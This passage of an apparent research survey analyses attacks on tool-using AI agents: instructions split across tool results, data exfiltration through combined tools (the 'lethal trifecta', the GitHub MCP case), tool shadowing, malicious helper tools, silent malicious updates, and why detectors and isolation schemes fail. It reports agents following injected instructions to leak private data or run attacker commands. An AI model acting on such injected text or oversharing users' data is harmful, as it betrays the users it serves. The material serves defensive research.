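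These rates depend on how the instruction was worded. Rashidi changed only the style of the instruction in the first result, and the success rate ranged from 25% to 75%. A low success rate in a test of timing may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

### Instructions split between results

An attacker may not need to put a complete instruction in any single result. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, split each malicious instruction into two fragments, for example one describing an action and the other its target. They used a separate cue to direct the agent to find the fragments, combine them and follow the combined instruction. The cue did not reveal the fragments' contents.

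The September 2026 study tested seven models on tasks involving email, Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. After each failed attempt, a program revised the fragments and cue using a record of the agent's actions. The program could run the target agent up to 129 times for each attack, so the reported rates apply to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the agent. Most of the tests of order and position, by contrast, used fixed wordings.

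In the main experiment, both fragments were in the same retrieved text, surrounded by thousands of tokens of harmless filler. Lee and colleagues then put the fragments in separate tool outputs and divided the filler between them. The average success rate across the seven models was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. The table compares these rates with those for the main experiment and for a complete instruction refined by the same kind of search.

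| Model | Complete instruction, no filler | Fragments in one text, 8,000 tokens | Fragments in separate outputs, 8,000 tokens | Fragments in separate outputs, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
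| Gemma 4 31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% | 47.6% |

The averages cover models with very different results. Qwen3.6 27B often combined fragments from one text but almost never did so from separate outputs, while Ministral 3 14B did so more often with separate outputs. GPT-5.6 Luna never carried out an instruction split between outputs.

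Lee and colleagues warn that these results do not isolate the effect of splitting an instruction across outputs, because they also repeated each fragment three times and added a short passage to the first output that encouraged the agent to remember and combine related information. Either change could have raised the success rate. The two columns for separate outputs therefore show that the attack can work, but comparing them with the other columns does not show how much splitting helped or hindered it.

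The test with separate outputs also seems to have been smaller. The main experiment used 81 pairs of a user task and an attack goal for each model. Every score for separate outputs is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that this test used only 27 pairs, the number in a single environment. In that case, the two averages represent 77 and 90 successes out of 189, a difference that could be due to chance.

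In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found that the surrounding text can matter a lot. They compared complete and split instructions, with and without filler, always within one retrieved text. They used the four models on which the attack had gained most, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

| Form of the instruction | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.3% | 25.3% |
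| Two fragments and a cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Splitting the instruction was useless on its own but very effective when combined with filler. Adding filler to a complete instruction did not help. The repeated search also mattered, since an earlier method that split instructions in long texts but did not revise them after failures averaged only 5.1% success across all seven models.

Lee and colleagues also removed fragments from attacks that had succeeded. The cue alone never worked. With one fragment and the cue, the success rate ranged from 0% to 29.3%, depending on the model and environment. Most attacks therefore needed both fragments, although some single fragments contained enough information for the agent to guess the rest.

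### What a check on each result can miss

Some defences use a detector to decide whether a text contains an injected instruction. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system classifies the context as contaminated or clean and returns a refusal if it finds contamination. An application could run the detector on each tool result as it arrives, or on all the results together.

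If the detector checks each result separately, it can clear every fragment even when the combination is unsafe. In the trip example, the hotel's page might describe what a booking summary should contain, and an email from the same attacker might specify where to send such summaries. Each could pass as ordinary business information when read without the other.

Lee and colleagues showed that several models can rebuild an instruction split across separate tool outputs. They did not measure whether detectors would miss them, and it is still unknown how often split instructions would get past a detector that reads one result at a time. A detector might flag the cue, which still has to appear somewhere and tells the AI system to look for hidden pieces and act on them.

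A detector that checks all the results together would receive both fragments. It would then have to find them among thousands of tokens and work out how they fit together, as the agent must for the attack to succeed. With parallel calls, the application can easily run this check after all the results have arrived and before the model reads any of them. But an attacker can also spread the fragments across results from different turns, so the check would have to include earlier results too.

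An application can instead examine the action the agent proposes. An email to an unknown address looks the same whether the instruction came from one result or two.

### The comparison that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the same attack on parallel and sequential calls, with the agent receiving the same results either together or one by one. Studies of timing instead vary where the hidden instruction appears or when the agent reads it.

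A poisoned result that arrives early in a sequence can influence more of the later calls, as the mechanism implies. Receiving several results together might also change how readily the model follows instructions in any one of them, but we can't predict this from the mechanism. A useful experiment would test these two effects separately.

To test the effect of grouping, a researcher could prepare two histories of the trip task with identical text in the three results. In one history, the model makes all three calls in a single turn, and in the other it makes them in three successive turns. The model would then read one of the histories and write only the next call. Since the content and its order would be the same, any difference in how often the model followed the hidden instruction would come from the grouping.

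A test of the total effect would run the agent from the user's request until it finished. One version of the application would allow several calls per turn, and the other would allow only one. The poisoned result would appear first, in the middle or last in the sequence, depending on the run. If grouping has no effect of its own, the sequential agent should be at greater risk than the agent that can make several calls per turn when it reads the poisoned result first, and at about the same risk when it reads it last.

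The researcher would also need to record whether the agent read the instruction, when it first departed from the task and whether it completed the user's request. Runs without poisoned results would show whether one way of calling tools was better at the task even without an attack. A later version of the experiment could increase the number of poisoned results. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which searches for hidden injections, separates the number of compromised sources from the number of instructions in its test settings, and that distinction would be useful here too.

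The number of runs needed depends on how often the attack works. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% one would take about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing 6% from 4%, which is closer to the rates for GPT-5.4 in the test of reading order, would take about 1,900. An experiment with a few dozen runs, a resistant model and a fixed attack would probably miss a real difference.

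## Harmless tools that together let data out

Applications often ask for permission one tool at a time. The user in the trip example might let the assistant search the mailbox, read the calendar, fetch web pages and send email. Each permission is reasonable, and the task needs all four. But together they also allow the attack hidden on the hotel's page to send the user's private messages to a stranger.

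### What a check on each tool misses

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tools from one MCP server. One tool runs commands but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the instruction to delete files. The other saves text to disk. An attacker can save a forbidden command in a file and then ask the first tool to run that file. The command gets through because the first tool checks only the request, not the file's contents.

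Zha and colleagues built a program that looks for such combinations in servers' source code. A language model proposes which tools could pass data to one another or enable one another. Fixed rules then keep only chains that start with untrusted input and end in a risky action. The researchers tested the program's reports on 100 servers in an isolated machine, and 19 of the 20 reports involving several tools were correct. They could not produce any of the 19 effects with the last tool alone, so a reviewer who tested only that tool would have missed them.

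The 19 chains came from nine servers, and some let an attacker run commands instead of stealing data. The program reported 8,422 chains across the full collection of 10,121 servers, but nearly all are unconfirmed. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that tool calls that each look acceptable can form a harmful sequence.

Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MCPHunt*, planted fake passwords and access keys in files, databases and web pages, then gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks. Some tasks asked only for a summary, report or script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. On these tasks, GPT-5.2 copied them across a boundary between tools or storage locations in 11.5% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 41.3%, with the other three models in between. Many of the copies went to other local files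 or databases, so these figures don't measure how often an outsider would have received a secret. Permissions for individual tools are of little help here, because the agent needed to read and write to do its job.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
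- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data away

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to collect private data and send it out. The attack fails if the agent lacks any of these three abilities. Willison argues that MCP makes it easy to combine them by accident, because it encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers. When one company's product leaks data, the company can usually block the route the data takes, but no company controls a set of tools that a user has combined.

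A single tool can have more than one of these capabilities. The mailbox contains both private messages and untrusted content, because anyone can email the user. The page tool brings in untrusted content and provides a way to send data out. As a result, removing any one tool from the trip assistant leaves the trifecta intact. The table assumes that only the user can add events to the calendar.

| Tool removed | Remaining private data | Remaining untrusted content | Remaining way out |
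|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mailbox, calendar | Mailbox, web pages | Email, web requests |
| Mailbox search | Calendar | Web pages | Email, web requests |
| Calendar | Mailbox | Mailbox, web pages | Email, web requests |
| Web page fetch | Mailbox, calendar | Mailbox | Email |
| Email | Mailbox, calendar | Mailbox, web pages | Web requests |

Two tools are enough for an attack. An assistant with only the calendar and page tools could follow a web page's instruction to put the user's appointments in a web address and request that address.

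Removing one tool can prevent the leak if the tools are more restricted. Suppose the page tool can open only the exact link the user supplied, and the mailbox search returns only messages written by trusted colleagues. Removing the page tool then removes the untrusted content, and removing the email tool removes the only way to send data out. Removing just the calendar or just the mailbox still doesn't help, because the other one contains private data.

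Data can leave by routes that are easy to overlook. Willison's examples include loading an image and showing the user a link to click. In September 2026, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reported weaknesses that exposed customer records through DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address. The name it looks up can contain stolen data. *Silent Egress* (2026) recorded agents' network traffic and found that tool calls could send out sensitive information that a check of the agent's written answer would miss.

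On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods for stealing data through Copilot.

### How a new tool adds flows

The trip assistant has three sources and two sinks, with the page tool counted as both. If s is the number of sources and k the number of sinks, the s × k baseline gives six possible flows. A new tool that only reads adds k flows, one to each existing sink, and a new tool that only writes adds s flows, one from each existing source. A tool that does both adds s + k + 1, because data can also pass from the tool back to itself.

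| Tool added to the trip assistant | Sources | Sinks | Possible flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Photo library, read only | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Team chat, post only | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Shared drive, read and share | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The shared drive is only one tool, but it doubles the number of possible flows. The number of flows also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 10 sources and 10 sinks has 100 possible flows, and one with 20 of each has 400. A person who approves the 40 tools in the larger case one by one never considers the 400 flows between them.

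Many of these flows are harmless or necessary. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, define the harmful part of a flow by removing everything that has a reason to be there:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

D_total is everything the agent retrieved from the source, and D_trans is the part of it that the agent sent to an outside party. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is anything else the task required. The rest of D_trans is the over-exposed data, D_OE. In the email to Priya, the travel dates are in D_int and the doctor's appointment is in D_OE.

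Lin, Wu and colleagues tested source-to-sink paths in five existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with no attacker involved. The agents over-shared in 759 of the 2,337 tests that followed the intended path (32%). In those 759 tests, about 80% of the data fields they sent were neither intended nor necessary. The researchers wrote requests specifically to trigger each path, and a group of language models judged what was necessary, so the 32% figure is not an estimate of how often agents over-share in everyday use.

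The type of data flow matters as well as the number of flows. In the *MCPHunt* tasks that did not require credentials, GPT-5.4 still copied credentials in 66.7% of runs that saved information from a web page, but in none of the runs that copied material from one file to another. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder because they arrive as a block of text, and the model has to remove the secrets itself. A database query, by contrast, can leave out the column that contains them. Across the five models, the type of flow explained about twice as much of the variation in copying as the choice of model did.

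### Parasites in the toolchain

In September 2025, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the building blocks of these attacks are among MCP servers. They divide an attack into three stages, which closely match Willison's three capabilities:

1. **Taking in instructions.** The agent reads an outside source, such as a web page or forum post, where the attacker has left instructions.
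2. **Collecting private data.** The agent follows them and uses a legitimate tool to read files, messages or other private records.
3. **Disclosing it.** The agent uses another legitimate tool to send the data to the attacker.

The servers came from two public directories, Pulse MCP and MCP Market, and the GitHub list Awesome MCP Servers. Zhao and colleagues kept only servers that they could start directly with `npx` or `uvx`, two common programs, which left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. The sample represents servers that are easy to install, not all servers or the most used ones.

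A language model classified the tools by which of the three stages each could serve, based on their descriptions and inputs. Three people then reviewed the classifications and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 possibly risky tools. The researchers ran these in Cursor, a programming application with a built-in agent, to test whether each worked as described, using fake secrets where they could. Of all the tools studied, 1,062 (8.7%) passed.

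The 1,062 exploitable tools belonged to 370 of the 1,360 servers (27.2%). Nearly all of these 370 servers had tools for only one stage, and just two had tools for all three. The main danger therefore comes from combining servers.

Servers that individually lack some of the three capabilities can together supply all of them, and the chance of this rises quickly as a user installs more servers. By a rough calculation, five servers chosen at random from this sample would have a less than 5% chance of covering all three capabilities. The chance would be about 21% with 10 servers and about 60% with 20. Real users don't choose at random, since someone who wants an assistant to research a topic and email the results will deliberately install tools that complement one another.

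### Exposure and successful attacks

The 27.2% figure refers to exposed servers, not successful attacks. A server counts as exposed if it has a working tool that reads private files, even if the user has no tool that could send them anywhere. An attack succeeds only if the agent also has the missing capabilities and reads the attacker's text, the model follows its instructions, and the application runs the calls. Some applications ask the user to approve each call, but usage figures that Zhao and colleagues cite suggest that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users turn on full automatic approval.

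The researchers tested 10 complete chains of popular tools, with 10 attempts each, in a version of Cursor set to run tool calls automatically. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. A chain that fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email worked eight times out of 10. Another, which had to read a work plan and disclose it in the name of a music collection, never worked. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any natural connection between the tools.

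A later test used the chain of web page, file and email with different models. Each model had the same exposure, but the results differed. The table combines results from three wordings of the attack and up to five applications.

| Model | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 | 60% |
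| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 | 0% |

Attack success also varied by application. Nine of the 12 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 happened in Codex, and none in two of the other four applications. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is encouraging, but the tests covered only three fixed wordings, and an attacker could keep revising the text until it worked.

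The census could also miss some exposure. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed complex software that was hard to set up. Some of these servers' tools may have failed the live test for that reason alone.

### A public bug report and private repositories

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a complete attack using GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. According to Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user had one public repository and several private ones, and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the public one's open issues, which are bug reports and comments. Data then moved in four steps:

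| From | To | Why the step was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | An issue in the public repository | Anyone can file an issue there |
| The issue | The agent's context | The user asked the agent to read the issues |
| The private repositories | The agent's context | The agent was using the user's account |
| The agent's context | A pull request in the public repository | The user's account can propose changes there |

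A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and in a public repository anyone can read it. This one revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Every tool was genuine and worked as intended. Invariant Labs states that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports the same and notes that the agent could reach the private information because it worked through the user's account.

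The attack was a demonstration on repositories set up for the purpose, so it proves that data could leak this way but not that criminals have used the method. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A careful user might have noticed the agent opening a private repository, but each request on its own was something a programmer might want.

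GitHub (2025) later added a scan for passwords and access keys in tool calls that involve public repositories. It acknowledges that public issues can contain instructions that trick agents into revealing such secrets. The scan wouldn't catch other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad. Invariant Labs instead suggests limiting the agent to one repository per session, which would stop data from moving from private repositories to public ones without removing any tools.

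### When one tool can do everything

A single powerful tool can be just as dangerous as a combination. Zhao and colleagues found two tools that could each serve all three stages of an attack. One ran commands, so it could download a web page, read a configuration file and upload the contents. A limit on the number of tools would not restrict an agent that had only this one.

A browser can also open strangers' pages, read any account where the user is signed in, and send text by filling in forms. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The extension faked a click rather than planting text on a page, but the case shows how much private data one browser tool can reach.

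Only two of the 12,230 tools in the census are of this kind, but that understates how often agents have them, because many programming agents can run commands without any added server. One harmless-looking addition to such an agent may be enough to complete the trifecta, as happened with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how anyone could submit a false error report using a key that Sentry customers publish on their websites. When a developer asked an agent to fix recent errors, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges.

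Tenet Security, the firm that discovered the attack, reported an 85% success rate across popular programming agents. The agent already had access to private files and the internet. The Sentry tool only supplied information, but it added a place where strangers could write.

Even a small set of tools can be unsafe, which is a reason to look at what the tools can do. One command tool may give an agent everything an attacker needs. An agent with 50 tools for arithmetic and unit conversion, however, has no private data to disclose and no way to send it. The number of tools matters mainly because each addition may supply a missing capability or open a new path for data. Before installing a tool, a developer should check what private data it can read, whether strangers can write to its sources, and where it can send text, and then compare the answers with what the agent can already do.

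## A malicious tool installed beside trusted ones

In the attacks described so far, the installed tools were genuine and the attacker planted text for the agent to read. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool for people to install. Such a tool can do harm on its own, but it can also interfere with the trusted tools around it. The main methods differ in where the malicious part is and whether the tool has to run for the attack to work.

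| Method | Malicious part | Whether the malicious tool has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | A description that changes how the agent uses another tool | No |
| Imitation | A name and description that resemble those of a trusted tool | Yes, in place of the trusted tool |
| False helper | A useful-looking step before or after a trusted tool | Yes |
| Malicious update | A later version of a tool that was harmless at first | Only if the update changes the code, not the description |

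### How a description can affect other tools

Suppose the user of the trip assistant has installed a weather tool from an unknown supplier. Its description explains how to request a forecast, but also includes an instruction to copy emails to the attacker's address. The assistant arranges the Lisbon trip without checking the weather. When it emails Priya, it adds the attacker as a hidden recipient. The log shows a call to the genuine email tool and none to the weather tool.

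A malicious tool's description can alter how an agent uses another tool, even if the user never calls the malicious one. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 31 attacks on MCP agents, calls this shadowing. It is possible because the application puts descriptions from different servers in the same context.

A malicious tool description is usually in the context before the first turn, so it can influence every call in every task until someone removes the tool. A poisoned tool result can influence only the turns after it is returned. If the application shows the model only a few tools at a time, a description it leaves out has no effect.

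Researchers use the names of these attacks inconsistently. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a list of 38 threats, has separate entries for imitation and for shadowing between servers, but its summary table describes both as name conflicts. Only the full entry on shadowing explains that one server's instructions can affect another server's tools. *MCP-DPT* (2026) uses "tool shadowing" to mean imitation, while *ETDI* (2025) calls imitation "tool poisoning". Figures published under the same name may therefore be for different attacks.

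Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) first disclosed poisoned MCP tools. Success rates for poisoned web pages and emails don't reliably predict how often this attack succeeds because, according to *MCP-ITP* (2026), attacks designed for tool results work much less well in tool descriptions.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a related attack in which a tool's new description contained an instruction to make an extra call the user had not requested. The attack achieved the attacker's goal in 20.2% of tasks on average across seven agent applications, all running GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code made extra calls in 297 of 300 tasks, while OpenCode made none in 300. Both used the same model, so the difference probably comes from the applications' prompts and how they run the model. The agent also called the tool with the malicious description, so this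 was not pure shadowing.

### A false helper before or after a trusted tool

A malicious tool can also interfere with a trusted one without giving the agent any suspicious instructions. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious tools that offer to prepare a trusted tool's input or check its output. If the agent accepts the offer, the malicious tool becomes part of the task.

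For example, a finance news tool in the LangChain framework requires a company's stock symbol. A malicious tool could be presented as a way to convert company names into symbols. GPT-4o mini could supply the symbols itself and use the news tool correctly, but it still called the converter when one was available. Other malicious tools were presented as ways to put a YouTube search into the required format, check structured data for mistakes or explain error messages.

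Once the agent calls the false helper, the attacker can collect data or alter it:

| Position | Collecting data | Altering data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trusted tool | A location checker asks for the user's current address as well as the place in the request | A search helper changes the keywords, so the genuine search returns misleading videos |
| After the trusted tool | A checking tool receives the trusted tool's results | A finance checker raises the stock prices by 10% before returning them |

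In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the other framework in the study, a tool may have no direct access to another tool's results. The agent passes those results to the malicious tool when it fills in the tool's arguments. In the trip example, a malicious tool could be described as a way to check the hotel dates for clashes, with the week's appointments as a required input. The assistant might then send it the doctor's appointment, even though every call appeared to be part of planning the trip.

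A malicious tool may have to compete with an honest one that offers the same service. Li, Cui and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5 a choice between Google Search and a malicious search tool advertised as giving fast responses. The model chose the malicious tool for all 30 questions. The order of the tools can matter as well as the wording, since Llama 3.1 tended to choose whichever tool was listed first.

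### The Chord scanner and its 66 tools

To find out how many real tools this attack could affect, Li, Cui and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. It tests each trusted tool in three stages:

1. **Hijacking.** Chord writes sample requests that need the trusted tool, then creates two false helpers, one to run before it and one to run after it. It tests each helper in five rounds. If fewer than three succeed, it rewrites the helper's description and tries again.
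2. **Harvesting.** Chord identifies data connected with the trusted tool, such as a search query or an address. It adds an argument asking for that data and checks whether the agent supplies it.
3. **Polluting.** Chord makes the first helper alter the trusted tool's input and the second alter its output. It then checks whether the change takes effect.

The researchers ran Chord on 37 LangChain tools and 29 LlamaIndex tools, mostly using GPT-4o, and confirmed the results by hand. The percentages below are shares of all 66 tools.

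| Attack | Worked before the trusted tool | Worked after it | Worked in at least one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 47 | 35 | 50 (75.8%) |
| Harvesting | 45 | 31 | 48 (72.7%) |
| Polluting | 35 | 25 | 45 (68.2%) |

The paper gives these totals as 75%, 72% and 68%. Its introduction implies that the last two are shares of the hijacked tools, but the results table shows they are shares of all 66. Among the 50 hijacked tools, harvesting worked on 96% and polluting on 90%, so once a false helper had become part of a task, Chord could nearly always use it for at least one of these attacks.

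The totals count any tool for which an attack succeeded at least once in five rounds, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts in each position would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Hijacking was much more reliable. Among the hijacked tools in each framework, the median success rate was 100% for a helper placed before the trusted tool. Polluting was less reliable, and half of the tools it affected were polluted in at least two of five rounds.

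The 66 tools were also not a random sample. The researchers began with 281 and kept those they could set up without paid accounts or complicated outside services. They call the affected tools "vulnerable", but a tool did not need to contain a bug to be affected. An attacker can exploit a legitimate tool's need for a stock symbol, and the tool's developer may have no practical way to prevent this.

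### Why this is not evidence about parallel calls

In their survey's section on parallel execution, Xu and colleagues describe *Les Dissonances* as showing how malicious content spreads when a model calls interdependent tools concurrently. This is inaccurate, because the attack depends on the malicious tool running before or after the trusted one. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues told their agents to call no more than one tool at a time. Xu and colleagues may have misread the paper's statement that developers import many tools simultaneously, which refers to installation.

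One of their results even suggests that parallel calls can get in the attacker's way. They tried the LangChain false helpers on two other models:

| Model | Hijacked, helper before | Hijacked, helper after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Llama 4 Scout often did not follow the instruction and called the helper and the trusted tool in the same turn. By then it had already written the trusted tool's input, so the helper could not change that input. However, the model also wrote many invalid calls, so parallel calling may explain only part of its lower rate. A helper called in the same turn could still collect any information the agent already had.

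The attack works only if a malicious tool posing as a helper is installed and the agent passes data between it and a trusted tool. The study is therefore evidence about how both the set of installed tools and chains of calls affect security.

### Why existing protections failed

Li, Cui and colleagues added four existing protections to agents using ten of the hijacked tools. The percentages show how often hijacking succeeded.

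| Protection | Helper before | Helper after | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 73% | |
| Removing data that a call does not need | 66% | 74% | The data fits the task, so it looks necessary |
| Removing tools that the request does not need | 67% | 57% | The helper's description can make it sound necessary |
| Marking tool results as data | 60% | 79% | The results contain no instructions to ignore |
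| Detecting injected instructions in results | 77% | 76% | The results contain no instructions to detect |

Each percentage comes from at most 50 attempts, so even the larger differences could be due to chance. Without protection, harvesting succeeded in 49% of attempts before the trusted tool and 46% after it. With the protections, it succeeded in 40% to 61% of attempts. Removing unneeded data was meant to prevent harvesting but made no clear difference.

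The researchers considered the tool filter the most effective of the four, but it sometimes removed the trusted tool too. Adding a claim that the helper was necessary restored roughly the original success rate.

Two systems that reorganise the whole agent also failed in demonstrations. IsolateGPT runs tools separately, but its planner still reads their descriptions. In a task about taxi fares, the planner placed a malicious tool, described as adding taxes and tips, after the genuine fare tool in all ten runs. IsolateGPT asks the user before one tool receives another's data, but a user may approve a request that seems to fit the task.

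The other system, ACE, plans the task before looking at the installed tools, then finds the tool whose description best matches each step. An attacker can write a description that matches better than the genuine tool's. In the demonstration, ACE always chose the malicious fare tool.

These protections mostly look for behaviour that departs from the user's task. A malicious tool posing as a helper avoids detection by doing something that seems useful for that task.

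### When a trusted tool changes

A tool can also become malicious after the user has approved it. Shen and colleagues call this a rug pull and note that an MCP server can silently replace its tools' descriptions. An application could detect this change by comparing the old and new text. Kan and colleagues' main attack instead changed a tool's code but left its name, description and inputs the same, so nothing suspicious entered the model's context.

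In the attack, a harmless tool that tidied text was installed first, then replaced with a version that did the same job but also performed one unauthorised action, such as disclosing a fake credential, placing an order through a test service or overwriting a file. These three actions were each tested in seven agent applications, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with 100 tasks for each of the 21 combinations. The attack succeeded in all 2,100 tasks, and the agent still returned the correct text in 99.6% of them. Across all the experiments, which included other models and tools, the average attack success rate was 97.6%.

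The harmful code ran inside the tool, so the attack needed only an ordinary call to that tool, and the 100% result is weak evidence of how easily the model can be fooled. The more useful finding is that all seven applications ran the new code under the permissions the user had given the old version. The researchers wrote the tools, made the updates and automatically approved calls when an application requested approval, so the study does not measure how often such updates happen.

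This attack needs only one tool. But every additional supplier gives the user another source of updates to trust, even if the agent rarely uses that supplier's tools.

### Whether a user would install such a tool

These experiments began with the malicious tool already installed or due for an update. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for a complete attack: a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does something harmful. The Chord results cover only the second and third, so they do not mean that 75% of agents or users are at risk.

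A malicious tool could plausibly reach users through a tool directory or through an update to a tool they already use. One directory, mcp.so, lists more than 20,000 tools from many contributors, and Li, Cui and colleagues report that some popular platforms accept tools without vetting them. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two MCP registries, Smithery and Glama. For malicious updates, Kan and colleagues recount a precedent from ordinary software, the XZ Utils case, in which a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor to a widely used Linux program.

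A false helper may be harder to spread than a general-purpose tool, because few users would look for a separate tool that formats YouTube searches. It could more plausibly spread as part of a bundle. LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools, so a developer who wants one tool could receive a malicious helper with it.

None of these studies measured how often people install malicious tools. Even a low rate could matter to someone who uses many suppliers. For illustration, if each supplier independently had a 0.1% chance of being malicious, a user with 40 suppliers would have about a 4% chance of having at least one malicious supplier. Forty tools from one trusted supplier would not carry the same risk.

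### What vetting, fixed versions and isolation would change

Vetting can keep out obvious threats, but current scanners miss many others. Hu and colleagues used coding models to create 1,300 malicious tools and add harmful code to 5,727 real ones. Scanners, including the commercial service VirusTotal, missed many of them and flagged many harmless tools.

A language model can review code well if the code is readable. In tests by Kan and colleagues, one model rejected 98.3% of malicious updates. When the researchers obscured the code with a commercial protection program, the model rejected only 6.7%, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. A stricter scanner rejected all three obscured malicious updates it was given, but also all 20 harmless ones that used the same protection. A platform could require readable code, but this would exclude some honest suppliers.

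False helpers are harder to vet because their code may match its description exactly. Many tools also normally send arguments to the supplier's server. The supplier can alter data on that server, and a reviewer of the installed code would not see the change.

Watching a tool run in an isolated test environment can reveal behavior that reading its code does not. Kan and colleagues ran 30 such checks on malicious versions of a tool and 30 on harmless ones, testing the same few versions repeatedly. All the checks on malicious versions raised an alert, and none on harmless versions did. But a version that behaved differently in the test environment passed. In a separate test with long documents, the checks took an average of 113 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for an earlier code review.

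Keeping a tool at an approved version stops later malicious changes to its local code, but also delays bug fixes. Allowing only small changes is a poor compromise. In Kan and colleagues' test, a limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 harmless ones, and one loose enough to allow all 40 harmless updates let two malicious ones through.

Kan and colleagues recommend tying the user's approval to the exact code that was reviewed, so any change requires a new review. *ETDI* proposes signed and versioned tool definitions, which would also make tools harder to imitate. A signature can confirm who published a tool and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. Locking the local version doesn't prevent changes to code that runs on the supplier's server, or protect the user if the approved version was already malicious.

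Isolation between servers would help most against shadowing. Shen and colleagues recommend labelling descriptions and results with their source and separating the context when the agent moves between servers with different levels of trust. If the model writing the email to Priya never sees the weather tool's description, that description cannot make it add a recipient.

Isolation can also limit the damage from a malicious update by denying the tool access to files and websites it does not need. It offers less protection against a false helper, because the agent deliberately gives the helper data. Li, Cui and colleagues suggest looking for data leaks and incorrect actions instead of trying to identify every malicious helper. They acknowledge that this can also fail when the data fits the task. For example, a tool that checks hotel dates has an apparent reason to receive the user's appointments,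 so the application has to decide whether the tool needs them.

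## Private facts inferred by combining results

An agent can reveal a secret even when every tool is honest and no attacker has interfered. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager, and the assistant reads four records:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Bank statement | A restaurant charge |
| Calendar | A lunch that matches the charge |
| Contacts | A card listing the lunch guest as a recruiter at a competitor |
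| Search history | A search about whether non-compete clauses are valid |

Together, the records suggest that the employee is looking for another job, though no single record shows it. If the assistant mentions this in the report, the manager learns something that wasn't needed to report the expenses.

The example comes from Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*. They define a task as open to this kind of leak if it meets three conditions:

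- The conclusion is sensitive, such as a health problem or a plan to change jobs.
- No single tool result supports the conclusion.
- At least two results together do support it.

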